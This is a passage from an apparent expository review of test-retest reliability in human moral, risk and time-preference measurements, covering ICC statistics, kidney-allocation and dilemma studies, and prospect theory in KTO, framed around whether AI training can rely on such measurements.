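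Models fitted to a person's answers from two sessions can disagree even if the person hasn't changed, because each model is based on only 60 answers. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating participants who answered the same questions as the real ones and always followed a fixed rule. In the larger study, the rule was to give the kidney to whoever had waited longer, break ties by the number of elderly dependents, and so on through the other features. Models fitted to the simulated participants' separate sessions agreed on only about 89% of pairs, before any correction for chance.

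Real participants' models agreed less often, about 80% of the time, and Boerstler and colleagues took the difference as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the simulated participants made no random errors, and such errors could also explain the difference. Someone with fixed weights who answers close calls inconsistently, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, would also produce session models that agree less often. A fairer baseline would simulate people with fixed weights and a realistic amount of noise.

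Boerstler and colleagues also compared models of different people to see whether participants agreed with themselves more than with each other. But they fitted each person's model to all of that person's sessions, so it had several times as much data as a model of a single session. The extra data reduces fitting error, which makes different people look more alike relative to how alike one person's sessions look.

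### The intraclass correlation

For a numerical parameter such as loss aversion, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in repeated measurements that is due to lasting differences between people. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe each measurement as a sum:

measurement = group average + person's difference from it + session shift + noise

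The session shift affects everyone equally, for example because practice makes the whole group bolder. The noise is whatever remains. Writing V for the variance of each part, there are two main versions of the ICC:

ICC for consistency = V(person) / [V(person) + V(noise)]

ICC for absolute agreement = V(person) / [V(person) + V(session) + V(noise)]

Suppose three people have loss aversions of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 in the first session and 1, 1.5 and 2 in the second. Everyone's loss aversion drops by 0.5, so the differences between people stay the same and the ICC for consistency is 1. The variance between people is 0.25 and the variance between sessions is 0.125, so the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.125) = 0.67.

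Consistency is enough for a psychologist who only wants to rank people by loss aversion, but an AI system that acts on a person's measured loss aversion needs absolute agreement between sessions. For example, a system trained on the middle person's first session would turn down a coin flip that wins $175 or loses $100, even though that person would want to take it by the second session.

Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, note that there is no consensus on which formula suits test-retest studies. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both the agreement and consistency coefficients. If the two are nearly equal, the group's average scores shifted little or not at all between sessions. If consistency is clearly higher, the average scores did shift, but the coefficients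 can't distinguish the effect of practice from a real change in values.

Neither version reveals much about individuals, since a moderate ICC can come from a mix of people who answer very consistently and people who answer at random.

### When people hardly differ

The ICC compares noise with the differences between people, so it can be low even if everyone is steady. Suppose each person's measured loss aversion varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the true values in a group have a standard deviation of 0.6, the ICC is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.9. If they have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, even though each person is just as steady.

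Psychologists call a version of this the reliability paradox, after Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017). In the Stroop task, for example, people find it harder to name the colour of blue ink when it spells "red". Nearly every experiment finds this effect, yet individual scores often have low test-retest reliability. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* explains that an effect is easier to detect when people vary little in how strongly they show it, but this also makes it hard to tell them apart.

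A low ICC doesn't always rule out a parameter as a training target. If nearly everyone puts the same weight on life years, a developer could use the group average for everybody. Mkrtchian and colleagues similarly propose replacing their "lapse" parameter, which measures random responding, with a constant. Its ICC was 0.01, partly because people barely differed on it. But the parameter also did badly in recovery tests, so a low ICC can have more than one cause. Reporting the noise in the parameter's own units, alongside the ICC, makes these causes easier to tell apart.

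Low reliability is still a problem when the developer compares groups, such as doctors and patients. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* criticises earlier papers for claiming that low reliability matters only for comparing individuals.

### How large a change has to be

The noise in a parameter's own units is called the standard error of measurement. It follows from the ICC and the standard deviation (SD) of the measurements:

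standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − ICC)

With an ICC of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1, noise makes up 40% of the variance, so the standard error is √0.4 = 0.63. A change between two sessions contains noise from both, so its standard error is 0.63 × √2 = 0.89. About 95% of changes due to noise alone will be smaller than 1.96 × 0.89 = 1.75, so we can't tell an individual change below that size from error at the 95% level.

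That change is so large that someone could move from the 19th percentile of the group to the 81st and still fall just short of it. Researchers who look for changes in many people can also expect false alarms. Out of 400 people whose values stayed the same, about 20 would cross the threshold by chance.

Averaging several sessions reduces the noise. The average of k sessions has 1/k of the noise variance of a single session, which leads to the Spearman-Brown formula:

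reliability of the average = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the reliability of one session. If r is 0.5, reliability rises to 0.67 with two sessions, 0.75 with three, 0.8 with four and 0.9 with nine. The formula assumes that the sessions are equally noisy, that their errors are independent, and that the person's underlying value stays the same.

Asking more questions in a single session is cheaper than running several sessions but may improve reliability less. Suppose half the variance is noise, three fifths of it from asking too few questions and two fifths from the person's state that day. Asking four times as many questions in one session raises reliability from 0.5 to 0.65. Spreading those questions over four days raises it to 0.8. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, which used data from more than 250 people, found that reliability improved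 with the number of trials but that a stable measure of a person might require more than one session.

### Fitting all the sessions together

Researchers often fit a model to each session separately and then calculate the ICC of the estimates. This understates how stable the underlying parameter is, because each estimate also contains error from the limited number of answers. Suppose 60% of the variance in the estimates comes from lasting differences between people, 10% from real variation between sessions, and 30% from estimation error. The ICC of the estimates is 0.6, but without estimation error the ICC would be 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86.

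A joint hierarchical model tries to recover that higher figure. It has two levels:

1. Each answer depends on the person's parameters in that session, for example through the Bradley-Terry formula.
2. Each person's parameters for the two sessions come from a group distribution, which has an average and a spread for each session and a correlation between sessions.

The model estimates all of these at once, including the correlation. It can separate estimation error from real variation because the first level implies how far estimates should scatter for a given number of answers. If a person's two sessions differ by no more than that, the model attributes the difference to estimation error. It treats any further scatter as variation in the person, which lowers the correlation.

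In Mkrtchian and colleagues' gambling task, the ordinary correlation between separate estimates of loss aversion was 0.72, and the ICC for absolute agreement was 0.68. In the joint model, the correlation was 0.87. Pike and colleagues found a similar increase across their five tasks, from an average of 0.43 to 0.64. But three parameters that had shown no reliability stayed at zero in the joint model.

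The joint model also represents uncertainty about reliability more accurately. It gave the ICC of Mkrtchian and colleagues' lapse parameter a 95% interval from −0.65 to 0.68, which is too wide to settle whether the parameter is reliable. Without the joint model, the interval was −0.08 to 0.14, which looks like firm evidence of no reliability.

Researchers should take the correlation between sessions directly from the joint model. Extracting each person's estimates from that model and correlating them gives a result that is too high, because data from each session influence the estimates for the other. Mkrtchian and colleagues avoided extracting the estimates for this reason.

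These results depend on the model's assumptions. The model normally assumes that people's parameters follow a bell curve, perhaps after a transformation, and that one correlation applies to everybody. It therefore fits poorly when some people answer consistently and others answer at random. It also assumes that answers are independent once the parameters are known, so if people remember what they chose last time, the effect of memory will be counted as stability in their values. If the formula for choices has the wrong form, the model's estimate of how much scatter to expect from estimation error may also be wrong.

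A high correlation from the joint model doesn't make the estimates from a single session more accurate. A developer who trains a system on those estimates also trains it on their errors, so the lower correlation between single-session estimates is the relevant one. The joint model's higher correlation shows what the developer could gain by asking more questions.

### What counts as a good score

Mkrtchian and colleagues use a common set of labels for the ICC, in which below 0.4 is poor, 0.4 to 0.6 is fair, 0.6 to 0.75 is good and above 0.75 is excellent. These cut-offs are conventions. On Koo and Li's scale, which appears in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, anything below 0.5 is poor and only scores above 0.9 are excellent. An ICC of 0.45 is therefore fair on the first scale but poor on the second, and 0.8 drops from excellent to good.

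The labels can also suggest more precision than the data support. Mkrtchian and colleagues' ICC of 0.68 for loss aversion counts as good, but with 49 people its 95% interval ran from 0.50 to 0.81, or from fair to excellent.

Liljequist and colleagues say that whether an ICC is good enough should depend on what the measurement is for. At 0.75, on the border of "excellent", a person's score has to change by about 1.4 standard deviations before we can tell the change from error. This reliability may be fine for a study that averages over hundreds of people, but it is a weak basis for a system that has to detect changes in one user's values.

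## How stable moral choices are in repeated tests

Few researchers have put the same moral questions to the same people often enough to calculate these statistics. Two teams have done it with kidney patients, and other researchers have tested dilemmas in which saving five people means killing one. In all these studies, most participants gave the same answer most of the time. In the kidney studies, participants changed their answers mainly on questions they found hard.

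### Repeated answers about kidney patients

Boerstler and colleagues began with a small study in which patients differed in decades of life gained, number of child dependents, daily drinks before diagnosis and past serious crimes. They recruited 30 people and analysed the 19 who answered at least half the questions. They intended three of the six repeated pairs to be controversial, but on two of those, more than 90% of answers favoured the same patient. Only the third divided people, by 59% to 41%, and on that pair participants gave their usual answer 90% of the time.

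The second study analysed responses from 52 people and used five features: years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, obesity, and the hours a patient could work after the transplant. Response stability was at least 99% on each of the three uncontroversial pairs and between 86% and 88% on the three controversial ones. According to the paper's abstract, people changed their answers to controversial pairs 10–18% of the time, although the averages in its tables range from 10% to 14%.

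In one of the controversial pairs, patient A would gain ten years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours, but had no dependents, had waited three years and was obese. Participants chose patient A 53% of the time. Their response stability averaged 86%, compared with the 59% expected from someone flipping a coin 20 times, so most of the disagreement was between people who had more or less settled on different patients.

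Some people were much more consistent than others. For each controversial pair, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer, while three or four split their answers almost evenly. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

Keswani and colleagues found much the same when 404 people chose between patients described by eight features. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The paper's text defines response stability as the share of answers that differ from the usual one, but its formula calculates the share that match. Only the formula is consistent with the paper's stated range of 50% to 100%.

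### Close calls

Response times don't suggest that people changed their answers because they were rushing. If they had been, discarding the quick answers should have made the rest look more stable. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, stability on the repeated pairs was 93.1% overall and 92.1% among answers that took at least nine seconds. On the pair described above, people took an average of 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual answer and 13.7 seconds when they didn't. Some of the slow answers may come from distraction, since the timer also runs when someone looks away from the screen.

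In one of the uncontroversial pairs, the patients differed in all five features, just as they did in the three controversial pairs, and stability was still 99%. So the instability probably doesn't come from people losing track when the patients differ in many ways at once.

A better explanation is that people waver when the two patients seem about equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. On the controversial pairs, participants with a larger gap gave more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). This figure may be too high, because the researchers fitted the model to all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. Wavering on a pair pulls its two patients' fitted scores closer together, which creates some of the correlation.

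Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the weights to the non-repeated pairs only, and they still found that people were less stable on closer calls. They argue that because instability depends on how difficult people find the question, it isn't just random noise. However, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will be less stable on closer calls even when the weights are fixed. Score gaps of 1.8 and 4.6 would produce stabilities of about 86% and 99%, roughly the figures for the controversial and uncontroversial pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study.

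Keswani and colleagues also found that people with more complex models were less stable. They measured complexity using entropy, which is low when a person's fitted model depends on one or two features and high when it depends about equally on many. Weighing eight features at once may plausibly make people less consistent. But inconsistency could also make a person's model look complex. If someone gave 60 answers by flipping a coin, chance patterns in those answers would give every feature some weight, even though the person used none of them.

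Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult pairs give the most information about how someone trades one feature off against another, so a researcher can't avoid these problems by asking only easy questions. They also note that someone who is indifferent between two patients can follow a consistent strategy and still choose differently on different days. That may be fine for the person choosing, but the patients have a strong interest in the result.

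### Agreement between models from different sessions

The repeated pairs are only a small part of the data. To use the rest, Boerstler and colleagues fitted models to different sessions and compared the models' predictions. Their baseline was simulated participants who followed a fixed rule. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and random forests, which combine many decision trees and can represent more complicated rules.

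| Average agreement between models | Same person, different sessions | Simulated person with a fixed rule | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, random forests | 80.9% | 88.3% | 75.2% |
| First study, logistic regression | 84.8% | 90.3% | 79.9% |
| Second study, random forests | 79.6% | 88.6% | 73.4% |
| Second study, logistic regression | 82.7% | 89.3% | 77.7% |

In the second study, the random forest models of simulated participants disagreed on 11.4% of pairs, even though the participants' rule never changed. Estimation error of that size would account for more than half of the real participants' 20.4% disagreement, leaving nine percentage points as evidence of instability.

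Even those nine points probably overstate how much people changed. The simulated participants made no random errors and followed a rule that was unusually easy to learn. In the second study, waiting time alone decided three quarters of randomly generated pairs. Someone who weighs all five features is harder to model from 60 answers, so the estimation error is likely to be larger for real people. However, the lowest agreement between random forests in the second study was 63% for real participants and 82% for simulated ones, so some people may have changed how they decided, or only answered very noisily.

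If chance agreement is 50%, the simulated participants' 88.6% is equivalent to 0.77 on Keswani and colleagues' measure of model stability, and the real participants' 79.6% to 0.59. So even a person who followed a fixed rule perfectly would score well below 1. Keswani and colleagues' estimation error could easily be larger, because they fitted models with eight features to the same number of answers per session. They report no simulated comparison, so a low score could mean that the person changed or that the model was a poor fit.

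Comparing sessions by elapsed time partly solves this problem. Estimation error should be about the same whether two sessions are two days apart or eight, so if people's values are gradually changing, models from sessions further apart should agree less. Keswani and colleagues found this pattern, but the rank correlation between model stability and elapsed time was only −0.12. Differences in elapsed time would therefore account for between 1% and 2% of the variation in stability ranks.

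The correlation was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but it was calculated from about 2,700 pairs of sessions from only 404 people, and pairs from the same person aren't independent. The longest gaps come mostly from people who completed all five sessions, which took them an average of 201 hours from start to finish. If those people answered more or less consistently than the rest, that could produce a weak correlation even if nobody changed over time.

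### Stable and unstable participants

Keswani and colleagues suspected that the averages combined different kinds of people, so they split participants at the median of response stability and again at the median of model stability. On both measures, 147 people were in the stable half and 153 were in the unstable half. Another 49 gave stable answers to the repeated pairs but had unstable models, and 55 gave unstable answers but had stable models.

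In both groups with stable answers, the fitted models became simpler over the sessions, as people relied more on their most important feature. People with unstable answers but stable models used a wide range of features throughout. People whose answers and models were both unstable had the most complex models, and their feature weights shifted the most from session to session.

A median split labels half the participants "unstable" no matter how consistent they all are, and it separates people just above the median from nearly identical people just below it. The formula for model stability is also a problem because it adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions instead of averaging it. Someone who completed five sessions with agreement of 0.5 between each consecutive pair would score 2.0, while someone who completed three sessions with agreement of 0.9 would score only 1.8. Unless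 the researchers adjusted for this, the split partly sorted people by how many sessions they attended.

The evidence for shifting weights needs similar care. In the group that was unstable on both measures, the total shift correlated with session number at 0.74. But this total is a sum of squared changes, so it cannot fall, and estimation error would make it rise from session to session even for someone whose values were fixed.

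Keswani and colleagues then tested how well different models could predict the participants' choices. They trained two kinds of neural network separately for each person, using 80% of that person's answers and testing on the rest. The network based on the Bradley-Terry formula had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The second network showed a similar pattern. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. Its gap was only five percentage points, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group, presumably because a pooled model can't capture what is distinctive about one person, even if that person is consistent.

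The 16-point gap shows that the unstable group's choices are a poor basis for predicting their other choices, but it doesn't show that their values changed. Someone who answers close calls at random will be hard to predict and will also tend to land in the unstable group, so the grouping and the prediction errors partly measure the same thing. Repeated pairs made up a fifth of the questions in each session. If some presentations of a pair were in the training data and others were in the test data, people who always answered that pair the same way would have been especially easy to predict.

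A change in the error rate over time would be better evidence. Someone with fixed weights and a constant amount of noise should be as hard to predict a week later as a day later. To test this, Keswani and colleagues trained the Bradley-Terry network on a single session and tracked its errors in batches of ten questions over the following sessions. For people who were unstable on both measures, errors increased significantly with distance from the training session in three out of four cases. When the network was trained on the second session, the increase was just short of significance.

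However, the increases were small. The researchers' regression relates the error rate to the logarithm of the number of questions since training. If this is the natural logarithm, a model trained on the first session would make errors on about 27% of choices in the unstable group after ten questions and about 31% after 240, at the end of the fifth session. For people who were stable on both measures, the rate would rise from about 15% to 17%. The gap between the two groups would grow only from about 12 points to about 14.

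Gradually changing values would produce this pattern, but so would growing carelessness. Also, only people who were still taking part answered the later questions. The results were less regular with the second kind of network. For instance, the most stable group's errors grew when the network was trained on the second, third or fourth session, but not when it was trained on the first.

### Sacrificial dilemmas

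In a sacrificial dilemma, people judge whether someone should act at all, whereas in a kidney choice someone receives the kidney either way. This difference could make judgments about sacrificial dilemmas more or less stable. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave people six dilemmas, each about an act that would kill one person to save five others. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "neither". They judged the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed so that participants would be less likely to remember their first answers.

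Among the 288 people analysed, 49% of ratings on the seven-point scale changed by at least a point between tests. On average, 14% of ratings moved from one side of the midpoint to the other, ranging from 8% on the most stable dilemma to 20% on the least stable. These reversals averaged 3.6 points. A further 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. Across the six dilemmas, 46% of participants had no reversals, 33% had one and 16% had two.

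The 14% measures how often two answers disagree, while the kidney studies' figures measure how often an answer departs from the person's usual one, so they aren't directly comparable. For the controversial kidney pair described earlier, two answers picked at random from the same person would disagree about 20% of the time. That is similar to the rate for the most unstable dilemma, although participants could also choose "neither" in the dilemmas.

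Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also asked whether people had reconsidered their judgments for good reasons. A considered change of mind should last, so they brought back 241 participants for a third session six to eight days after the second. The odds of a reversal between the second and third sessions were about five times as high if the person had reversed on that dilemma between the first and second. A second reversal takes someone back to the side they started on, so many of the changes did not last. We would expect this if people have fixed but weak leanings on some dilemmas and each answer is a random draw.

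The participants' own accounts also gave no sign that reflection caused most of the reversals. The 16% who said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it made only about 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions. Scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking didn't predict who would reverse. People aren't always aware of why they change their minds, so these results don't rule out reflection as the main cause.

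The average test-retest correlation for a single dilemma was 0.66 between the first two sessions and 0.74 between the second and third. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare the first figure with earlier results for other moral questionnaires, which range from 0.44 to 0.82, and conclude that responses to sacrificial dilemmas don't seem unusually unstable. The comparison may slightly understate the stability of these responses, because questionnaire scores typically combine several answers, which averages out some of the noise, while the dilemma correlations are for single ratings.

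Parameters fitted to many dilemmas can benefit from the same averaging. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* cites earlier research on a model with three parameters, which measure how much a person's judgments depend on consequences, how much they depend on moral norms, and how strongly the person prefers inaction in general. Test-retest correlations were above 0.80 for the first two but only 0.41 for the preference for inaction. A developer who trained a system on all three would have fairly repeatable measures of how people respond to consequences and norms, but a much noisier measure of how reluctant they are to act.

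### Who took part

All of these participants were laypeople deciding imaginary cases, with nothing at stake for themselves. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people may not take such tasks as seriously as real decisions. If so, some of the instability comes from the measurement, and their real judgments could be steadier. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that doctors or kidney patients might give different results. A transplant doctor may have a settled policy for cases that a layperson is considering for the first time. But expertise may help less than one might hope, since Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite several studies in which morally irrelevant factors influenced professional philosophers as well as laypeople.

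Dropout could also have affected the results, especially in the larger kidney study. Keswani and colleagues' sessions took about 22 minutes each, which may have driven away people who found the choices tedious or upsetting. In the dilemma study, about 90% of the people who passed the first attention check came back a week later, so the returning participants were much closer to the original sample. The researchers then excluded 68 of the 356 returning participants because they failed the second attention check, which may have made judgments look steadier than they were in the full sample.

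## How stable risk, time and learning parameters are

Economists and psychologists have retested far more people on risky choices than on moral dilemmas. They have also retested people on choices about delayed payments and on games in which players learn from wins and losses. They summarise each person's answers in parameters such as loss aversion, and some methods for training chatbots use formulas that contain the same parameters.

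### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a language model on outputs that people have labelled desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derived it from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman asked people what sure amount of money they considered equivalent to a gamble. They proposed these formulas for the value of gaining or losing an amount x:

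value of a gain = x^0.88

value of a loss = −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent of 0.88 means that each extra dollar counts for slightly less than the one before, and the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 means that a loss counts for 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Both numbers are medians, and individuals varied.

KTO uses neither number. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with an S-shaped logistic curve, because the exponent made training numerically unstable:

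value of a desirable output = D / (1 + e^(−β(r − z)))

value of an undesirable output = U / (1 + e^(−β(z − r)))

Here r measures how much more likely the model has become to produce this output since training began, on a logarithmic scale. The reference point z is the average of r over the model's own outputs. β controls how quickly the curve flattens, and D and U are the weights on desirable and undesirable outputs.

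Developers tune β, D and U to get good results. By default, β is 0.1 and the weights D and U are both 1, so there is no loss aversion. Based on experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing D and U so that desirable examples have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. If anything, this favours gains over losses, although they suggest the opposite for tasks such as preventing toxic outputs. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes a different training method, likewise describes KTO's weights as a way to handle unequal numbers of good and bad examples.

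One experiment in the KTO paper used a weighting close to human loss aversion. With equal numbers of good and bad examples, setting D to 0.5 and U to 1 makes losses count twice as much as gains. Compared with equal weights, this lowered the trained model's score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 52.6 to 30.5 and its maths score from 53.5 to 47.0, while its coding score rose slightly. The curve that KTO takes from psychology did help, since replacing it with a straight line cut the reasoning score to 6.1.

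For KTO, it matters whether people would label the same outputs desirable next month, but not whether their loss aversion stays the same. The stability of that parameter would matter for an assistant that chose investments or insurance based on a user's measured attitude to risk.

### Self-reports and gambles

The broadest evidence on attitudes to risk comes from *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which combined data from 33 long-running surveys, with 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. In some measures, people report how willing they are to take risks. In others, they report how often they do risky things such as smoking or drinking, or complete behavioural tasks in which they make actual choices, for example between gambles.

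Answers from two surveys can differ because each contains random error or because people have changed. Random error lowers the correlation by the same amount whether the surveys are one year apart or ten, while the effect of change grows with time. Bagaïni and colleagues used a model that separates the two on this basis:

correlation after t years = reliability × (1 − change + change × stability^t)

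Reliability is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. It is also the correlation we would see if we could repeat the measurement with no time passing. Change is the part of the differences that aren't random error that can shift over the years, and stability is how much of that part carries over from one year to the next.

Suppose reliability is 0.6, change is 0.5 and stability is 0.8. The correlation is then 0.54 after one year and 0.33 after ten, and it never falls below 0.3. If reliability is only 0.25 and the other two values stay the same, the correlation is 0.23 after one year. Most of that shortfall is measurement error, but someone who saw only the correlation might conclude that attitudes to risk are unstable. The model can't separate measurement error from changes that come and go between surveys, so its estimate of error includes effects such as a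 bad mood on the day.

| Type of measure | Reliability | 95% interval | Average correlation with other measures of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Frequency of risky behaviour | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.34 | 0.20 |

The three types of measure showed similar patterns of change, so behavioural tasks have low retest correlations mainly because they are noisy. The number of questions doesn't explain the noise, since most behavioural tasks have many trials and most of the self-report measures have only one question. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that people who answer a general question about risk draw on memories of many past decisions, whereas a gambling task covers only a few minutes and may also test how good people are with numbers.

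Stable answers may also reflect something other than attitudes to risk. Reliability was 0.91 for questions about smoking but 0.18 for questions about how often people took ethical risks. Smokers may keep smoking because they are addicted, whatever they think of the danger.

The measures also correlated weakly with each other, averaging 0.17 across all pairs and about 0.1 or less between measures of different types. Noise alone can't explain correlations this low. If a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.61 and a gambling task with a reliability of 0.25 captured the same attitude, their correlation should be about √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39.

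For two behavioural tasks, the same calculation gives a maximum correlation of 0.25, close to the observed average of 0.20. Gambling tasks may therefore largely measure the same thing, but unreliably. If people did both tasks on the same day, though, their mood that day could also have raised the correlation. Either way, a developer who retested users only on the questionnaire could find it reliable even if it poorly predicted which gambles they would accept.

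### Paraguay and Boston

Two studies seem to disagree about whether economic preferences last. Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, followed households in rural Paraguay from 2002 to 2010 and found that choices in risk experiments did not predict the same people's later choices. Meier and Sprenger (2015), in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, questioned visitors to a free tax-preparation service in Boston twice, about a year apart, and found correlations between people's first and second answers that they considered high by the standards of psychology.

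However, the Boston study measured patience, while the near-zero correlations in Paraguay were for risk. The Paraguay study also asked about patience, such as whether people would rather have 50,000 guaraníes today or 75,000 in a month. Answers in 2007 predicted answers in 2009 with a standardised coefficient of about 0.4, compared with a correlation of 0.46 between choices a year apart in Boston. The Paraguay figure comes from only two villages and is too uncertain to rule out zero, but it gives no reason to think the two studies conflict on patience.

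Neither the change of task nor the passage of time is likely to explain the near-zero correlation for risk. People bet real money on a die in 2002 and answered hypothetical questions in 2007, but when they answered those same questions again only two years later, in 2009, the correlation was still close to zero. Chuang and Schechter reviewed earlier studies of risk and found correlations between 0.13 and 0.55 in those with at least 100 people. They saw no clear pattern by length of interval or by whether participants could win real money.

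Confusion is a more plausible explanation. The hypothetical questions began with a choice between 50,000 guaraníes for sure and a coin flip that paid either 50,000 or 100,000. The coin flip can't turn out worse, yet 19% of people in 2007 and 27% in 2009 chose the sure amount, even after a second explanation. If just as many confused people picked the coin flip by luck, 38% in 2007 and 54% in 2009 did not understand the question. Half the participants had five years of schooling or less. Leaving out everyone who chose the sure amount did not raise the correlation, but the sample would still have included the confused people who picked the coin flip.

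The Paraguay measure was also coarser, with only five gambles, compared with 22 choices in Boston. The Boston researchers excluded people who switched back and forth within a list of choices, which probably removed some of the noisiest answers. They analysed 203 of the 250 people who took part in both years. Poverty alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the studies, because the Boston participants also had low incomes.

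### How steady the Boston participants were

In Boston, 73% of individual choices were the same in both years, but the fitted parameters were less stable. Present bias, which measures how much people mark down anything they can't have right away, had a correlation of 0.36 between years. The monthly discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each further month of delay, had a correlation of 0.25. Meier and Sprenger calculated both parameters from where a person switched from the earlier payment to the later one in three lists, so a mistake in one list could affect both.

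The choices may look more stable than people's patience was, because about 23% of participants always took the earlier payment and 16% always took the later one. Someone in either group could become much more or less patient without changing any answers.

To interpret the observed correlation of 0.46, Meier and Sprenger simulated people whose preferences never changed. With the noise level estimated from their own data, the simulated correlation was only 0.09. But that estimate assumed that everyone had the same preferences, so it counted real differences between people as noise. With a noise level closer to those in earlier studies, the simulated correlation was 0.45. Fixed preferences and random errors could therefore produce the observed correlation, although the simulation doesn't rule out real changes in preferences.

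More than 99% of the simulated people switched back and forth within a list, compared with 14% of real people. Real people probably choose a switching point and then answer the rest of the list to match, so their errors are not independent from one question to the next. This makes extra questions in the same list less useful than they would be if the errors were independent.

Life events explained little of the change in people's answers in either study. The Boston researchers had tax records of income, unemployment and dependents, and the Paraguay researchers asked about income, theft and illness. Some effects may fade too quickly for a yearly survey to detect. Chuang and Schechter cite a study in Mali that surveyed people every week and found they were more patient after a windfall.

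Group averages were much more stable than individuals' parameters. Meier and Sprenger's estimate of present bias for the whole sample was 0.712 in 2007 and 0.706 in 2008, and their estimate of the discount factor was 0.954 in both years. *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences* (Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos, 2016) also found very stable group results over three rounds of questions between 2013 and 2015. A group average can stay the same when some people's parameters rise and others' fall, so these results are weak evidence about whether an individual's parameters are stable.

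### Gambling and learning games

Behavioural tasks can be much more reliable than the average in Bagaïni and colleagues' review. When Mkrtchian and colleagues retested people on a gambling task after two weeks, the ICC was 0.78 for risk aversion and 0.68 for loss aversion. The researchers first used 90 gambles to find the point where each person was indifferent between gambling and a sure amount, then asked 120 more questions around that point. Participants had an average of 17 years of education, so most probably understood the task.

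Mkrtchian and colleagues think adjusting the gambles to each person helped, since earlier studies had found correlations of only about 0.25 to 0.61 for loss aversion. But they didn't test unadjusted gambles, and their choice of model may also have helped.

Even these parameters shifted between sessions. Average loss aversion fell and participants' choices became more consistent, although they accepted about the same share of gambles as before. A system that relied on the first session would therefore have somewhat overestimated how much participants disliked losses two weeks later.

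Parameters from a learning game were less reliable. Participants chose 200 times among four slot machines whose chances of winning and losing kept changing. The learning rate, which measures how far people adjust their expectations after a surprise, had an ICC of 0.60 for wins and 0.63 for losses. Sensitivity, which measures how much people care about a win or loss, had an ICC of 0.52 for wins and 0.45 for losses. Mkrtchian and colleagues suggest that people may still have been learning how the game worked during the first session, and that a practice session might help.

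Even a reliable parameter may not carry over from one game to another. Pike and colleagues found that parameters with similar meanings generally did not agree across their five tasks, even when they had the same name, such as "learning rate". The exception was parameters that measure how consistently people choose. A learning rate from one game therefore seems to describe how someone plays that game, and may not describe how they learn elsewhere.

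When a parameter changes between two sessions, it is hard to tell why. In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, Schurr and colleagues (2024) had people repeat seven tasks over 12 weeks and report their mood each week. Many of the parameters varied with practice and mood. Some of what looks like noise in a two-session study may therefore be predictable, and a developer could correct for it by recording how often someone has done the task and how they feel that day.

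### Questionnaire answers over the years

Questionnaire researchers usually report rank-order stability, meaning that people keep their positions relative to each other even if everyone's score moves. In Paraguay, answers to questions about trust were considerably more stable by this measure than the results of any of the experiments. Answers to more specific questions tended to be more stable. For instance, people's trust in their close neighbours was usually more stable than their trust in people in general.

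Chuang and Schechter compared answers about trust in fellow villagers from 39 people who responded in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Answers given eight years apart were not significantly less correlated than answers given closer together. The researchers interpret this as evidence that most of the variation is measurement error, since real change should build up over time. With so few people, though, they could easily have missed a modest decline in the correlation.

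In Boston, 113 people rated their general willingness to take risks in both years, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.58. Meier and Sprenger cite correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 for the main personality traits, but researchers usually measure these traits by combining many questions. For single questions or short sets, correlations are about 0.2 to 0.3. In Bagaïni and colleagues' comparison, self-reported attitudes to risk were slightly less stable than personality traits. Behavioural tasks were less reliable than even questionnaires about feelings, which we would expect to vary.

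Chuang and Schechter point out that people may have a firm idea of who they are, or of what they are supposed to say, which may partly explain why their questionnaire answers are stable. Someone who thinks of himself as trusting will probably say so every time, whether or not he lends money to his neighbours.

### Chatbot ratings

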